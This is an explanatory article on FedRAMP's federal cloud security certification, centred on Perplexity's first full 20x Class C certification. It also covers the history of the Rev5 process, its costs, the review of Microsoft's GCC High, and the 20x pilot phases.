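# Perplexity and the First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification

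## FedRAMP, its certification classes and the Perplexity decision

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of commercial cloud services before US federal agencies use them. It is run by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. On 2 November 2026 FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x, its newer and more automated review process. The certified product is the Enterprise and API Platform of Perplexity, an American company whose AI service searches the web and answers questions with citations. According to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026), the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public list of services, dates the certified status from 28 October. Class C is the second-highest of four classes and corresponds roughly to the level FedRAMP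 formerly called "Moderate". According to K. Sophie Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026), Perplexity's certification counted as the first because no earlier Class C certification under 20x had complied with the Consolidated Rules for 2026, the rulebook FedRAMP published in June. OpenAI's ChatGPT and more than a dozen other products already held Class C certifications from the 20x pilots, and Class C is common under the older process.

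### Who does what

A cloud service is software or computing capacity that a company runs on machines it controls and customers use over the internet. When a federal agency uses one, government information passes through computers the agency does not run. Even a question typed into a search service can reveal what an official is working on, and the provider may keep a record of it. The agency must still protect that information, but it cannot inspect the provider's systems as it would its own, so it needs evidence from the provider. Because many agencies may want the same product, it makes sense to gather that evidence once and share it.

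FedRAMP's (2026) Class C rules require the provider to supply a certification package containing an overview of the service, a record of how it meets each requirement, and a real or example copy of the reports the provider will issue after certification. The provider is responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including anything a consultant or assessor wrote. It must also file the application itself. FedRAMP previously let assessors apply on a provider's behalf, but found that this made it unclear who was responsible for the contents.

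An independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP checks the provider's evidence. Many people in the industry still use the older name, third-party assessment organization (3PAO). For Class C, the assessor must have finished its work within the three months before the application. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, a recognized assessor may review what has changed instead of starting again. Perplexity's assessor was 360 Advanced (2026), a cybersecurity and compliance firm in Florida.

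The provider chooses and pays its assessor under a private contract to which the government is not a party. Like a company's financial auditor, the assessor is a separate firm paid by the party it examines. The main safeguards are FedRAMP's recognition of assessors and its own review of the package. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed collecting the prices of these assessments, but it dropped the idea after companies objected that the figures were proprietary, according to a public FedRAMP notice.

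FedRAMP reads the finished package and decides whether to certify the service. Each agency then makes a separate decision about whether to use it.

### Certification and authorization to operate

Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act, the programme's governing statute, a FedRAMP certification confirms that a product has completed FedRAMP's process. The resulting package contains the essential information an agency can use to make its own decision. The certification does not permit any agency to use the product. Each agency decides that through an authorization to operate (ATO), in which a senior official accepts the risk of running a particular information system. FedRAMP has no authority to accept that risk for the agency.

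Suppose a department wants its policy analysts to use a certified AI search service. The department's security staff first categorize their own system by the damage that would follow if the analysts' queries leaked or someone tampered with the answers. Then they read the certification package. If the analysts will look up only published statutes and news, the package may cover most of what the official needs to know. If the department also wants to connect the service to internal case files, the package covers less, because the department itself will choose which files to expose and which staff may search them. The official might approve the first use and refuse the second, even though the service and its certification are the same.

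FedRAMP advises agencies to document in the authorization what they configure and operate themselves and which extra controls their use requires. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires the agency to notify FedRAMP and send it a copy of the ATO letter after the agency's official signs. A second agency can reuse the certification package, which saves a great deal of work, but its own official must still sign an authorization.

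People have often missed this distinction. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP reported that providers frequently mistook its certification, then called "authorization", for a government-wide ATO. It also said that federal employees often believed they could use any "authorized" service without their agency's oversight, and that some agency security officials adopted services assuming FedRAMP was overseeing them, sometimes without opening the package. FedRAMP gave no figures, so the extent of the problem is unclear, but the same mistake still appears in good reporting. In the article on Perplexity, Will wrote that the new certification "allows" GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use the platform, but under FedRAMP's rules only those agencies' own authorizations can do that.

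### Type, path and class

Each certified service in the Marketplace has a certification profile, which FedRAMP defines as the combination of its type, its path and its class.

A FedRAMP certification is one of two types, Rev5 or 20x. Rev5 is named after the fifth revision of Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A Rev5 provider describes in writing how it implements the controls, and the assessment covers the service at one point in time. A 20x provider must instead demonstrate a set of security outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators, and keep checking them, largely through automation. In early November 2026 FedRAMP counted 557 certified services, of which only 37 were 20x, and most of those came from the pilots. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme will accept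 no new Rev5 certifications from 11 June 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

The path is how the service came to FedRAMP. On the Agency path, the provider finds a federal agency to sponsor it, and the certification starts from that agency's ATO. On the Program path, the provider submits its package directly to FedRAMP and needs no agency sponsor. FedRAMP itself sponsors 20x certifications, so they follow the Program path. A provider may not seek both Rev5 and 20x Program certifications for one product. It may hold a Rev5 Agency certification alongside a 20x Program certification, although FedRAMP strongly discourages this as confusing for everyone.

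The class, from A to D, indicates the level of assurance, which depends on how much information the provider has committed to supplying, in what depth and how often. Requirements accumulate, so a Class C provider must meet everything in Class B and more. FedRAMP notes that Class C and D providers promise agencies details about how they run their services that they would typically never share with private customers. That commitment costs money, so services in the higher classes will generally cost agencies more.

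The uses listed in the table below come mainly from FedRAMP's guidance to agencies and a summary by the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The descriptions of assurance adapt the wording of FedRAMP's January proposal, which graded packages by how much information they contained.

| Class | Old level | Typical use | Assurance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No impact level; succeeds the "FedRAMP Ready" status | Pilots, testing, public information, very few users | A minimum of information, partly from existing commercial security reports |
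| B | Low | Light or small-scale services; most Low-impact agency systems | A small amount of information |
| C | Moderate | Common enterprise services, including agency-wide ones; most Low- and Moderate-impact systems | A typical amount for federal use, with greater detail for agency decision-makers |
| D | High | Mission-critical services; most agency systems at any impact level | The largest amount, from the deepest assessment |

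An agency may depart from these presumptions. FedRAMP considers Class B adequate for some Moderate- or High-impact systems, and Class C for some High-impact ones, if the agency adds compensating controls, which are its own safeguards for what the package lacks. Class A is a starting point. According to the assessment firm Schellman, FedRAMP advises agencies against authorizing a Class A service for more than 12 months unless its provider is working towards a higher class. Services can move to a higher class, as Perplexity's did. An earlier version of its Marketplace entry, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, listed it in Class B.

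Not every class is open under 20x. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027. On 16 November it also announced a pilot for Class G, a separate class meant for cloud services that government bodies provide to one another.

Class alone is a poor guide to what a package contains. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists Perplexity as 20x, Program, Class C; ChatGPT as "20x Pilot", Program, Class C; and other services as Rev5, Agency, Class C. Filtering the Marketplace for Class C returns all of them, although the providers worked under different rules and produced different kinds of evidence.

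### Why FedRAMP dropped Low, Moderate and High

The old names came from FIPS 199, a Federal Information Processing Standard that NIST issued in 2004. It grades the harm that an organization, its assets or individuals would suffer if outsiders read the information (a loss of confidentiality), someone altered or destroyed it (integrity) or its users could not get at it (availability). Low impact means a "limited" adverse effect, Moderate a "serious" one and High a "severe or catastrophic" one. An agency rates each kind of information in a system on all three counts and then gives the system an overall level. A public events calendar might rate Low on all three. A benefits database could rate Moderate or High, since a leak would expose applicants and an outage would delay payments.

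A system's impact level depends on what the agency puts into the system and what it uses the system for, and a provider selling one product to fifty agencies cannot know either. FedRAMP nonetheless used the same labels, Low, Moderate and High, for the provider's product, where they described the set of requirements in the assessment. When FedRAMP consulted on new names in early 2026, many respondents took a "Moderate" label to mean that someone had already accepted the risk of using the product in any Moderate-impact system. FedRAMP called this a "critical misconception" in its notice of 25 February.

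FedRAMP first considered numbered levels but chose lettered classes because the Defense Department already grades cloud services by numbered Impact Levels. The change reached the Marketplace on 4 May 2026, as FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) announced. On the same day, FedRAMP renamed "FedRAMP Authorization" to "FedRAMP Certification" to reserve "authorization" for what agencies do. The old names remain in parentheses, as in "Class C (Moderate)", until 31 December 2026, according to MAD Security's *FedRAMP's Biggest Terminology Change in Years*.

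The letters probably won't end the confusion. In *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the classes represent "the level of security" a service provides. FedRAMP says the classes show assurance rather than the level of security, and that some companies with excellent security will pay only for Class A or B to keep their government prices near their commercial ones.

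FedRAMP has not been fully consistent about how the classes relate to the impact levels. It tells agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for the levels, yet its July announcement described Class C as replacing the Moderate level, and its guidance matches each class to the impact levels for which it is usually adequate. An official in a hurry will probably keep reading Class C as Moderate. That does little harm when the official is choosing which packages to look at first, but it becomes a problem if the official treats the class as a judgment of the product and doesn't read the package.

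### "Certified" or "Validated"

FedRAMP's pages use different names for a service that has passed the 20x process. The January proposal had two labels, "FedRAMP Certified" for Rev5 and "FedRAMP Validated" for 20x, each with six numbered levels. A FedRAMP page on Marketplace designations still uses "Validated" for 20x services. The same page describes a "number-based level system" directly above a table of lettered classes, which suggests that FedRAMP only partly updated it.

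FedRAMP now labels both Rev5 and 20x services "FedRAMP Certified". In its February notice, it rejected "Validated" as a second label, agreeing with commenters that having two would confuse government buyers, and promised Marketplace filters to separate Rev5 from 20x. The Marketplace has since listed ChatGPT, a 20x service, as "FedRAMP Certified", and the November home page shows a running total of "FedRAMP 20x Certified Services". For 20x products, the more useful distinction is now between pilot and full certification, which the Marketplace has displayed only since 21 October 2026, a week before the date on Perplexity's Class C listing.

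## Federal cloud review before 20x, 2011 to early 2025

In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and computing, told agencies to move to cloud services where feasible. According to the news organization ProPublica, each agency separately vetted the services it used, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal security requirements differently. A company could therefore face a new review of the same product for each agency it sold to.

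OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011 to replace those separate reviews with a shared one. In the founding memorandum, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, federal chief information officer Steven VanRoekel (2011) promised less duplication, more consistency and lower costs. All providers would meet a standard set of controls, accredited outside firms would test those controls, and the finished packages would go into a repository that any agency could consult. The chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA) would form a Joint Authorization Board (JAB), which would review the services in most demand and grant them "provisional" authorizations. For other services, an agency could run the review itself to the same standard and share the package.

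GSA's slogan for this was "do once, use many times". The expensive part, testing the service, would happen once, and each later agency would read the results and sign its own ATO.

Agencies did reuse packages. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found 300 authorized services in April 2023. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the 24 major agencies held 1,478 authorizations for them, or about five per service. The same agencies had held 390 authorizations in June 2017. Use of FedRAMP was mandatory, but in 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they sometimes used cloud services from outside the programme, and one of them used 90. Nine agencies reported that they were still doing so in the last three months of 2022.

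### The Rev5 process, step by step

Under Rev5, as under earlier versions of the control catalogue, a provider on the Agency path began by finding a sponsor. The sponsoring agency's security staff were the first in government to read the package, so they had to sort out whatever was unclear or missing, which benefited every later agency. Providers told GAO that some agencies wanted to use their products but would not take on the cost of sponsoring them. In a 2022 FedRAMP survey, providers and assessors called the need for a sponsor a "major pain point".

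The provider then wrote a system security plan explaining how its service met each required control. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) lists 156 controls at the Low level, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. The controls include regular scans for known software flaws, an up-to-date inventory of the system's components, and a list of unresolved weaknesses with a plan for fixing each. The system security plan also included diagrams of the system's boundary and of how data moved inside it. FedRAMP advised providers to assign at least a technical writer, a technical expert and a project manager to the work.

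Next, the independent assessor drew up a test plan, checked the controls and scan results, and tried to break into the system. FedRAMP told providers to freeze development during testing, which was awkward for companies that update their software constantly. The assessor reported its findings with a recommendation, and the provider responded with a "plan of action and milestones", a schedule for fixing the remaining weaknesses.

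The sponsoring agency reviewed all of this and met with the provider and the assessor. According to FedRAMP's *Authorization*, reviewers commonly had to resolve contradictions between the written descriptions of controls, the diagrams and the assessor's report. They could also order more tests, for example if the assessor had not checked whether federal data was encrypted. The agency's official signed the ATO if the remaining risk was acceptable. FedRAMP then checked that the package was complete and listed the service's weaknesses consistently before approving it for reuse across government. FedRAMP's guidance calls this last check "cursory", but it could take a long time.

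FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) requires the provider, after approval, to scan its operating systems, web applications and databases every month and to post an updated inventory and list of weaknesses. An independent assessor tests the service again each year. Every agency using the service must review these materials itself, because the sponsor has no duty to review them for the others. A service that loses its last agency customer can stay on the Marketplace if the provider keeps meeting these requirements, with a notice that no federal body is monitoring it.

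### What it cost

For its 2024 report, GAO asked six agencies and 13 providers about their costs. Most could offer only estimates, and GAO warned that the sample could not represent the whole programme. Agencies put the cost of sponsoring one service at between $12,000 and $706,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored from 2020 to 2022, roughly $10 million in total. The Small Business Administration estimated $18,000 for each of the two it sponsored.

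Eight providers reported costs of $300,000 to $3.7 million. Much of the difference came from which expenses they counted. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor's fees, while a small business's $3 million included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. The lower figures therefore probably understate what companies spent. Several providers had built their products for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them to meet federal rules, for instance by replacing their encryption.

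### The 2022 Act and the presumption of adequacy

FedRAMP operated under OMB's memorandum until the end of 2022. The *FedRAMP Authorization Act*, passed on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, put the programme into law for five years and will expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. The Act created a FedRAMP Board to replace the JAB and required GSA to find a way to automate security assessments.

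The Act also gave legal force to reuse. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is "adequate for use" in its own authorization. Before the Act, an agency could repeat the work simply because it did not trust another agency's review, but now it needs a reason. It may add requirements if it has a "demonstrable need" for them. If it finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient", it must document why.

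The presumption concerns the assessment, so an agency can accept that an assessor tested a service properly and still decide not to use it because the assessment lists, say, twelve unresolved weaknesses. But the presumption makes FedRAMP's own decision more important, because if FedRAMP approves a weak package, every later agency receives it with a legal presumption in its favour.

During the change of boards, the JAB stopped work before a replacement route was ready, stranding providers that had already spent money on its process. In a September 2024 letter, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) complained of "indefinite uncertainty and monitoring costs" for these companies. The committee had asked GSA about the problem in November 2023, and GSA had replied that it was working on a transition strategy to minimize disruption.

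### What OMB ordered in July 2024

The Act required OMB to issue new guidance. On 25 July 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, signed by its director, Shalanda Young (Young, 2024). The memorandum cancelled the 2011 memorandum and directed FedRAMP to grow from about 300 services to "many thousands". In 2011 the government had mainly wanted to rent computing infrastructure, for which a large agency might need only a few suppliers. By 2024 the same agency could use hundreds of specialized applications, each from a different company.

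To make room for them, Young created authorizations that FedRAMP's director could grant without an agency sponsor, the forerunner of today's Program path. She also told FedRAMP to let providers release changes without advance approval and to stop pushing companies to build separate versions of their products for government.

Young gave GSA 18 months, until January 2026, to start receiving evidence in machine-readable form where possible. Agencies had 24 months to ensure their own tools could read and produce it. PDF and Word files would not count, because software cannot reliably extract and compare their contents. GSA was already late, since Congress had wanted automated assessments by December 2023.

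The memorandum also excluded some services from FedRAMP, including "search engines". It did not define the term or mention AI services that search the web and write answers, and it left FedRAMP to publish guidelines on which services were excluded.

Young wanted growth without a loss of scrutiny. FedRAMP was to be "an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers, including claims about encryption.

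### FedRAMP at the start of fiscal 2025

FedRAMP (2025) wrote a year later that it had been "in crisis" when fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024. Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes almost two. A newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to authorize 50 that year. Little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. At that rate, FedRAMP would have needed about another six decades to reach 2,000.

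FedRAMP wrote this account while promoting 20x, which GSA had announced in March 2025, so it had a motive to make the old process look bad. But its complaints match what GAO and the House committee reported. In December 2023, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, reported waits of 12 to 18 months for a new product and 4 to 12 months for approval of a significant change to an existing one.

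FedRAMP cleared its backlog without automation. Starting in December 2024, it moved nearly all its staff onto the queue. The FedRAMP Board also allowed a narrower final review, in which reviewers would check whether agencies had the information they needed instead of trying to eliminate every risk. FedRAMP completed 131 Rev5 authorizations that fiscal year and cut its final review to under 30 days. Much of the earlier delay had therefore come from how FedRAMP used its staff and how much it tried to settle in the final review.

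### Microsoft's government cloud

In March 2026, a ProPublica investigation of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) showed that a long review was not necessarily thorough. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and the meeting service Teams, for information whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. The reporters drew on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, several of them anonymous.

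The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted it. Data can pass through many servers between sender and recipient, and a general promise of encryption does not show whether the data is readable on any of them. Microsoft said the request was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. One former reviewer told ProPublica that the review never got past Exchange.

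According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had hired as assessors, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because assessors might hesitate to criticize a paying client in an official report. Kratos rejects this account, stands by its assessment, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams.

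In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the talks and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the work the department and the assessor had already done.

FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, reopened the case in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. The main reason, according to the team's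 summary, was that refusal would affect agencies already using the product.

Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater". Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write M-24-15, said the public does not expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong. Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that staff and budget cuts under the Trump administration had since reduced it to little more than a rubber stamp. It had about two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

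GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It defended FedRAMP in general, citing stronger oversight since 2020, and said the programme's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. That is a narrower job than Young described. GCC High's package fell short even by this standard, because the review team had concluded that its gaps would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions".

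Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of its authorization. It also said FedRAMP never passed on the team's critical findings. Bergin conceded that the diagrams were always missing something but blamed the lack of any standard for drawing them. His complaint had some basis, since FedRAMP added detailed instructions for data flow diagrams to its templates in 2023 because providers kept getting them wrong. But FedRAMP had also given Microsoft a template during the review, and former staff said Amazon and Google routinely produced this kind of detail.

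After three years, FedRAMP could not tell whether Microsoft encrypted data properly throughout GCC High, and it later approved the product without finding out. This does not prove that the product was insecure.

### What automated evidence could have changed

Automation could have helped most with vulnerability management. If Microsoft had supplied a continuous feed of scan results and repair dates, FedRAMP's software could have flagged late repairs as they happened. Rev5 already required machine-readable scan results, but only monthly, and agency staff were responsible for reviewing them.

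Automation would have helped less with encryption. An agreed data format would have ended the argument over how to draw the diagrams, but software can test whether a connection is encrypted only if someone has identified that connection. Two people involved in building cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are partly built on decades-old code. An automated report based on an incomplete map could show no problems even if some of the unmapped connections were unencrypted.

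Automation would not remove the assessor's conflict of interest. The provider builds the data feed and decides what goes into it, so an independent assessor still has to check that nothing important is missing, and the provider still pays the assessor's firm. Automation would probably make outright deception harder, because a continuous feed is harder to stage than a demonstration, though a dishonest provider could still leave things out of it. Federal prosecutors have accused a former Accenture employee of telling colleagues to hide the true state of a cloud platform during demonstrations for assessors. She has pleaded not guilty.

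Agencies also need some facts that are not technical settings, such as who maintains a system. The Justice Department barred non-US citizens from maintaining its systems without a waiver. In 2025 it learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China on its cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told department officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice. Access logs might have shown where the engineers were, but only if someone had asked for that information.

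Customers' reliance on Microsoft's GCC High determined the outcome of FedRAMP's review, and better evidence would not have solved that problem. FedRAMP let agencies use the product during the review, and the Justice Department's approval encouraged others to adopt it. Microsoft also sold it to defense contractors such as Boeing, which had to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's standards. By December 2024, even with conclusive proof of a serious flaw, FedRAMP would have had to either approve the product or disrupt everyone who relied on it. Automation could help FedRAMP reach a decision before so many agencies depend on a product, but FedRAMP would still have to be willing to refuse approval.

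## The 20x pilots, March 2025 to spring 2026

On 24 March 2025, while reviewers were still clearing the backlog by hand, GSA announced that FedRAMP would work with industry to develop the automated process that Congress and OMB had ordered. FedRAMP tested the new process, called FedRAMP 20x, in two pilots, first at the Low level and then at Moderate, and changed the requirements after each.

### What GSA announced

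In its press release, GSA promised "authorization in weeks for most cloud offerings". It also said that simple, low-impact services would no longer need an agency sponsor and that engineers would find the new security requirements easy to implement. GSA had not yet written those requirements and planned to develop them with cloud companies in public working groups. According to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches FedRAMP revamp* (2025), GSA wanted automated checks to replace annual assessments and to cover more than 80% of the security requirements, which providers had until then addressed with written explanations.

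At an industry event the same day, Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said the programme was so expensive and burdensome that most companies never considered it. He wanted FedRAMP to set the standards and private companies to build the tools for meeting them. FedRAMP had previously committed to running its own government-wide platform for security evidence. It later admitted that it had put millions of dollars into a strategy that seemed likely to fail for lack of money. Mondaq (2025) reported that the goals first published for 20x also included using the commercial security frameworks companies had already invested in.

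A month later, FedRAMP (2025) released three draft standards for comment. One listed the first Key Security Indicators (KSIs), the security outcomes a provider would have to demonstrate. Another, the Minimum Assessment Scope, defined which systems and information an assessment had to cover. The third would let providers make most kinds of significant change to a service by notifying agencies rather than asking permission first.

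### Staff and money

FedRAMP's workforce was shrinking as it took on the 20x pilots. According to MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled*, the programme had about 80 contractors in late 2024, but by March 2025 it was on course to have none. About 18 federal employees remained, more than the year before. In February, FedRAMP began cancelling its monthly monitoring meetings with providers it had already approved. Those who left in April included 26 contract reviewers who had just finished a three-month push to work through the backlog.

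The team fell to 20 people in July and recovered to 28 by September, with a goal of 43 for the following year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). Its budget dropped from $22 million to $11 million during fiscal 2025.

ProPublica attributes the cuts to the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. FedRAMP attributed at least part of the fall in its budget to having spent the temporary money it got from the American Rescue Plan, a 2021 pandemic relief law. MeriTalk's sources said most of the contractors left because their contracts expired. These accounts are compatible, since not renewing an expiring contract is also a cut.

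Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP who had moved to the security company Zscaler, said 20x was "born out of a necessity" because the contractors were gone, the budget had been cut, and FedRAMP had to innovate to keep going (Friedman, *FedRAMP program to leverage industry expertise as work begins*, 2025). This helps explain the timing, although the idea of automation went back to the 2022 Act.

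### Phase 1: what a provider had to submit

The Phase 1 pilot tested whether automated evidence could support a certification at the Low level. Companies could enter without an agency sponsor if their product was "cloud-native" software, meaning it ran mainly on a cloud platform's standard components, which engineers configure through code. The product also had to run on a cloud service that FedRAMP had already approved and use only approved outside services. These conditions limited the pilot to fairly easy cases, because the host's data centres and basic infrastructure had already been reviewed and software can read configurations written as code.

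The Phase 1 list from FedRAMP (2025) contains 51 KSIs under ten themes, including access management, change management and recovery planning. Each KSI condenses several older NIST controls. One requires every user to log in with a method that is hard to intercept or impersonate. To check this, a provider could write a script that retrieves every account's login method from its identity system and returns "true" only if all of them qualify. The script can run every day, whereas a Rev5 assessor would test the login policy once a year.

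Other KSIs are harder to automate. One requires a dedicated security staff and budget with executive support, and another requires the provider to "apply zero trust design principles", which means checking every access request, even those from inside the network. A script could confirm parts of these, but a person still has to judge whether the budget is adequate or the design is sound.

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 (Archive)* lists what an initial submission had to contain:

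- an explanation of the provider's approach and the reasons for it;
- a summary by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor of how it had done its assessment;
- the assessment itself, in one version for people and one for software, marking each check as true, false or partial, with the evidence and the assessor's verification;
- a schema, which tells other software how to read the data;
- a proposal or prototype for reporting a significant share of the checks continuously.

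FedRAMP then discussed the package with the provider and its assessor. If the package qualified, FedRAMP listed the service as "In Process" while the provider met any outstanding requirements. The provider also had to set up an online repository of its security information for agencies and write instructions for configuring the product securely. Finally, FedRAMP took the provider and assessor through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would handle an imagined event such as a break-in.

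A provider that passed received a 12-month certification, which FedRAMP then called a "pilot authorization". During that year, the provider had to correct any checks that were still failing or only partly true. A Phase 1 certification therefore did not mean the service had met all 51 KSIs.

### Phase 1: results

More than 30 providers told FedRAMP they planned to take part, and eight posted drafts of their packages for public review. By 26 June, four had made complete submissions. In July, FedRAMP certified its first four services under 20x (FedRAMP, 2025). They came from Flock Safety, which makes licence plate readers; InfusionPoints, which hosts and secures other companies' cloud systems; Meridian Knowledge Solutions, which sells training software; and Vanta, which sells software for managing security compliance.

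FedRAMP received 26 complete packages between 30 May and 18 August, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. In August, FedRAMP (2025) said this was more services than the old Joint Authorization Board had processed in its last four years. The comparison makes the pilot look better than it should, because it counts packages submitted to the pilot but services processed by the board.

FedRAMP finished only 13 of the reviews before the phase ended on 30 September, and it blamed unexpected demand for the shortfall. The next day the federal government shut down for lack of funding, and FedRAMP could not meet with providers for six weeks. It reviewed the remaining packages during Phase 2.

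FedRAMP's published totals for Phase 1 differ slightly: its review of the fiscal year counts 27 submissions and 13 certifications, while its *Timeline* lists 26 submissions and "an initial 12" certifications. Thirteen is the better figure because the *Timeline* gives 144 certifications of both types for the fiscal year, and subtracting the 131 under Rev5 leaves 13, which is also the number of completed reviews. The 12 may come from an earlier count. The 27th submission may have been incomplete, since the recap counts only complete packages.

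If the figure of 13 is right, every review that FedRAMP completed in Phase 1 ended in a certification. That is weak evidence of leniency, because providers could fix problems before the final decision and the weaker packages may still have been waiting. But it also means outsiders had no example from Phase 1 of a service that FedRAMP reviewed and rejected.

### Phase 2: a smaller pilot at a higher level

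FedRAMP had planned to open 20x Low to everyone before it piloted Moderate. Over the summer it changed the order, because Moderate was the most widely used level and companies kept asking about it. In August it hoped to finish the Moderate pilot by December and open both levels to the public by January 2026.

Waterman announced in September 2025 that FedRAMP would aim for ten Moderate certifications in Phase 2. Companies could apply only if they had submitted a complete Phase 1 package that FedRAMP had not rejected, if their product met FedRAMP's criteria for prioritized AI services, or if they sold trust centers or governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which 20x depended on. Trust centers share a provider's security information with its customers, and GRC software collects and tracks security evidence.

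After the shutdown, FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025) delayed all the planned phases by about three months and set a "hard cap" of ten general participants. Applicants now had to present a proposal showing they understood the process and had a plan for meeting every requirement. In December, FedRAMP (2025) chose a first group of three, all of which had passed Phase 1: Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems; Meridian; and Paramify, a GRC company. FedRAMP planned to choose up to seven more in January.

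The pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP's recap (FedRAMP, 2026) says that the program received 14 qualifying submissions, certified the first group on 6 March and had certified six more providers by 27 April. The total was nine if all three members of the first group passed. The Timeline lists "an initial 8" under March, which is probably an earlier count. FedRAMP has not explained how 14 submissions fit with a cap of ten, but the word "general" suggests that it admitted some services, perhaps the prioritized AI products, outside the cap. It certified more providers after April, including Secureframe, another compliance software company, which announced its certification on 26 June.

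### What the pilots tested

In Phase 1, FedRAMP focused almost entirely on the KSIs and on whether providers could check them automatically. Phase 2 added most of the requirements surrounding those checks. Providers had to keep validating their services after the assessment, find and fix vulnerabilities under new rules, recommend secure settings to customers and share their security data with agencies. By November 2025, they had 11 standards and policies to follow.

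*Secureframe Achieves FedRAMP 20x Moderate Authorization* (Bonnie, 2026) describes a system the company built to collect evidence directly from the computers running its live product and evaluate it continuously. Secureframe also attended structured workshops with FedRAMP and worked with Coalfire as its assessor. Bonnie is a marketer at Secureframe, which sells this kind of automation, so her account is better evidence of what the company built than of how well it worked.

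Other participants did more than report. According to FedRAMP, Meridian's system could in some cases enforce a secure configuration automatically. For example, if an engineer opened a network connection that should be closed, such a system could close it again instead of only marking the check as failed and leaving the repair to someone else.

In its Phase 2 recap, FedRAMP listed practices that made reviews much faster. Some were about presentation, such as consistent data files and showing the assessor's comments next to the provider's results. Two others concerned the reliability of the evidence. Providers stated exactly what would make a check fail, and assessors read the code that performed it. For example, a script that tests whether stored data is encrypted might look at only two of a company's three databases. It would keep returning "true" even if the third were unencrypted. An assessor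 who looked only at the results would miss this, but one who read the code might notice. Since FedRAMP singled out reading the code, presumably not every assessor in the pilot did it.

FedRAMP concluded from Phase 1 that KSIs could show a service's security in near real time and improve "confidence and overall security". The pilots support the claim about showing security better than the claim about improving it. More than a dozen companies built working systems that FedRAMP's reviewers could use, but FedRAMP's recaps included no measurements of security, such as whether these providers fixed flaws faster than comparable Rev5 providers.

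The participants were also unusual. GRC tools were the largest category of submissions in Phase 1, and in Phase 2 FedRAMP gave the companies that sell them a separate path into the pilot. Companies that sell compliance automation already have much of the necessary software and can advertise the result, advantages that a payroll software company, for example, lacks.

### What the pilots changed

After Phase 1, FedRAMP's *RFC-0014 Phase Two Key Security Indicators* proposed rewriting KSIs that had proved "ineffective, unclear, or insufficient" and adding new ones at both levels. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* later counted 63 KSIs in 12 themes. FedRAMP revised the list again for the 2026 rules.

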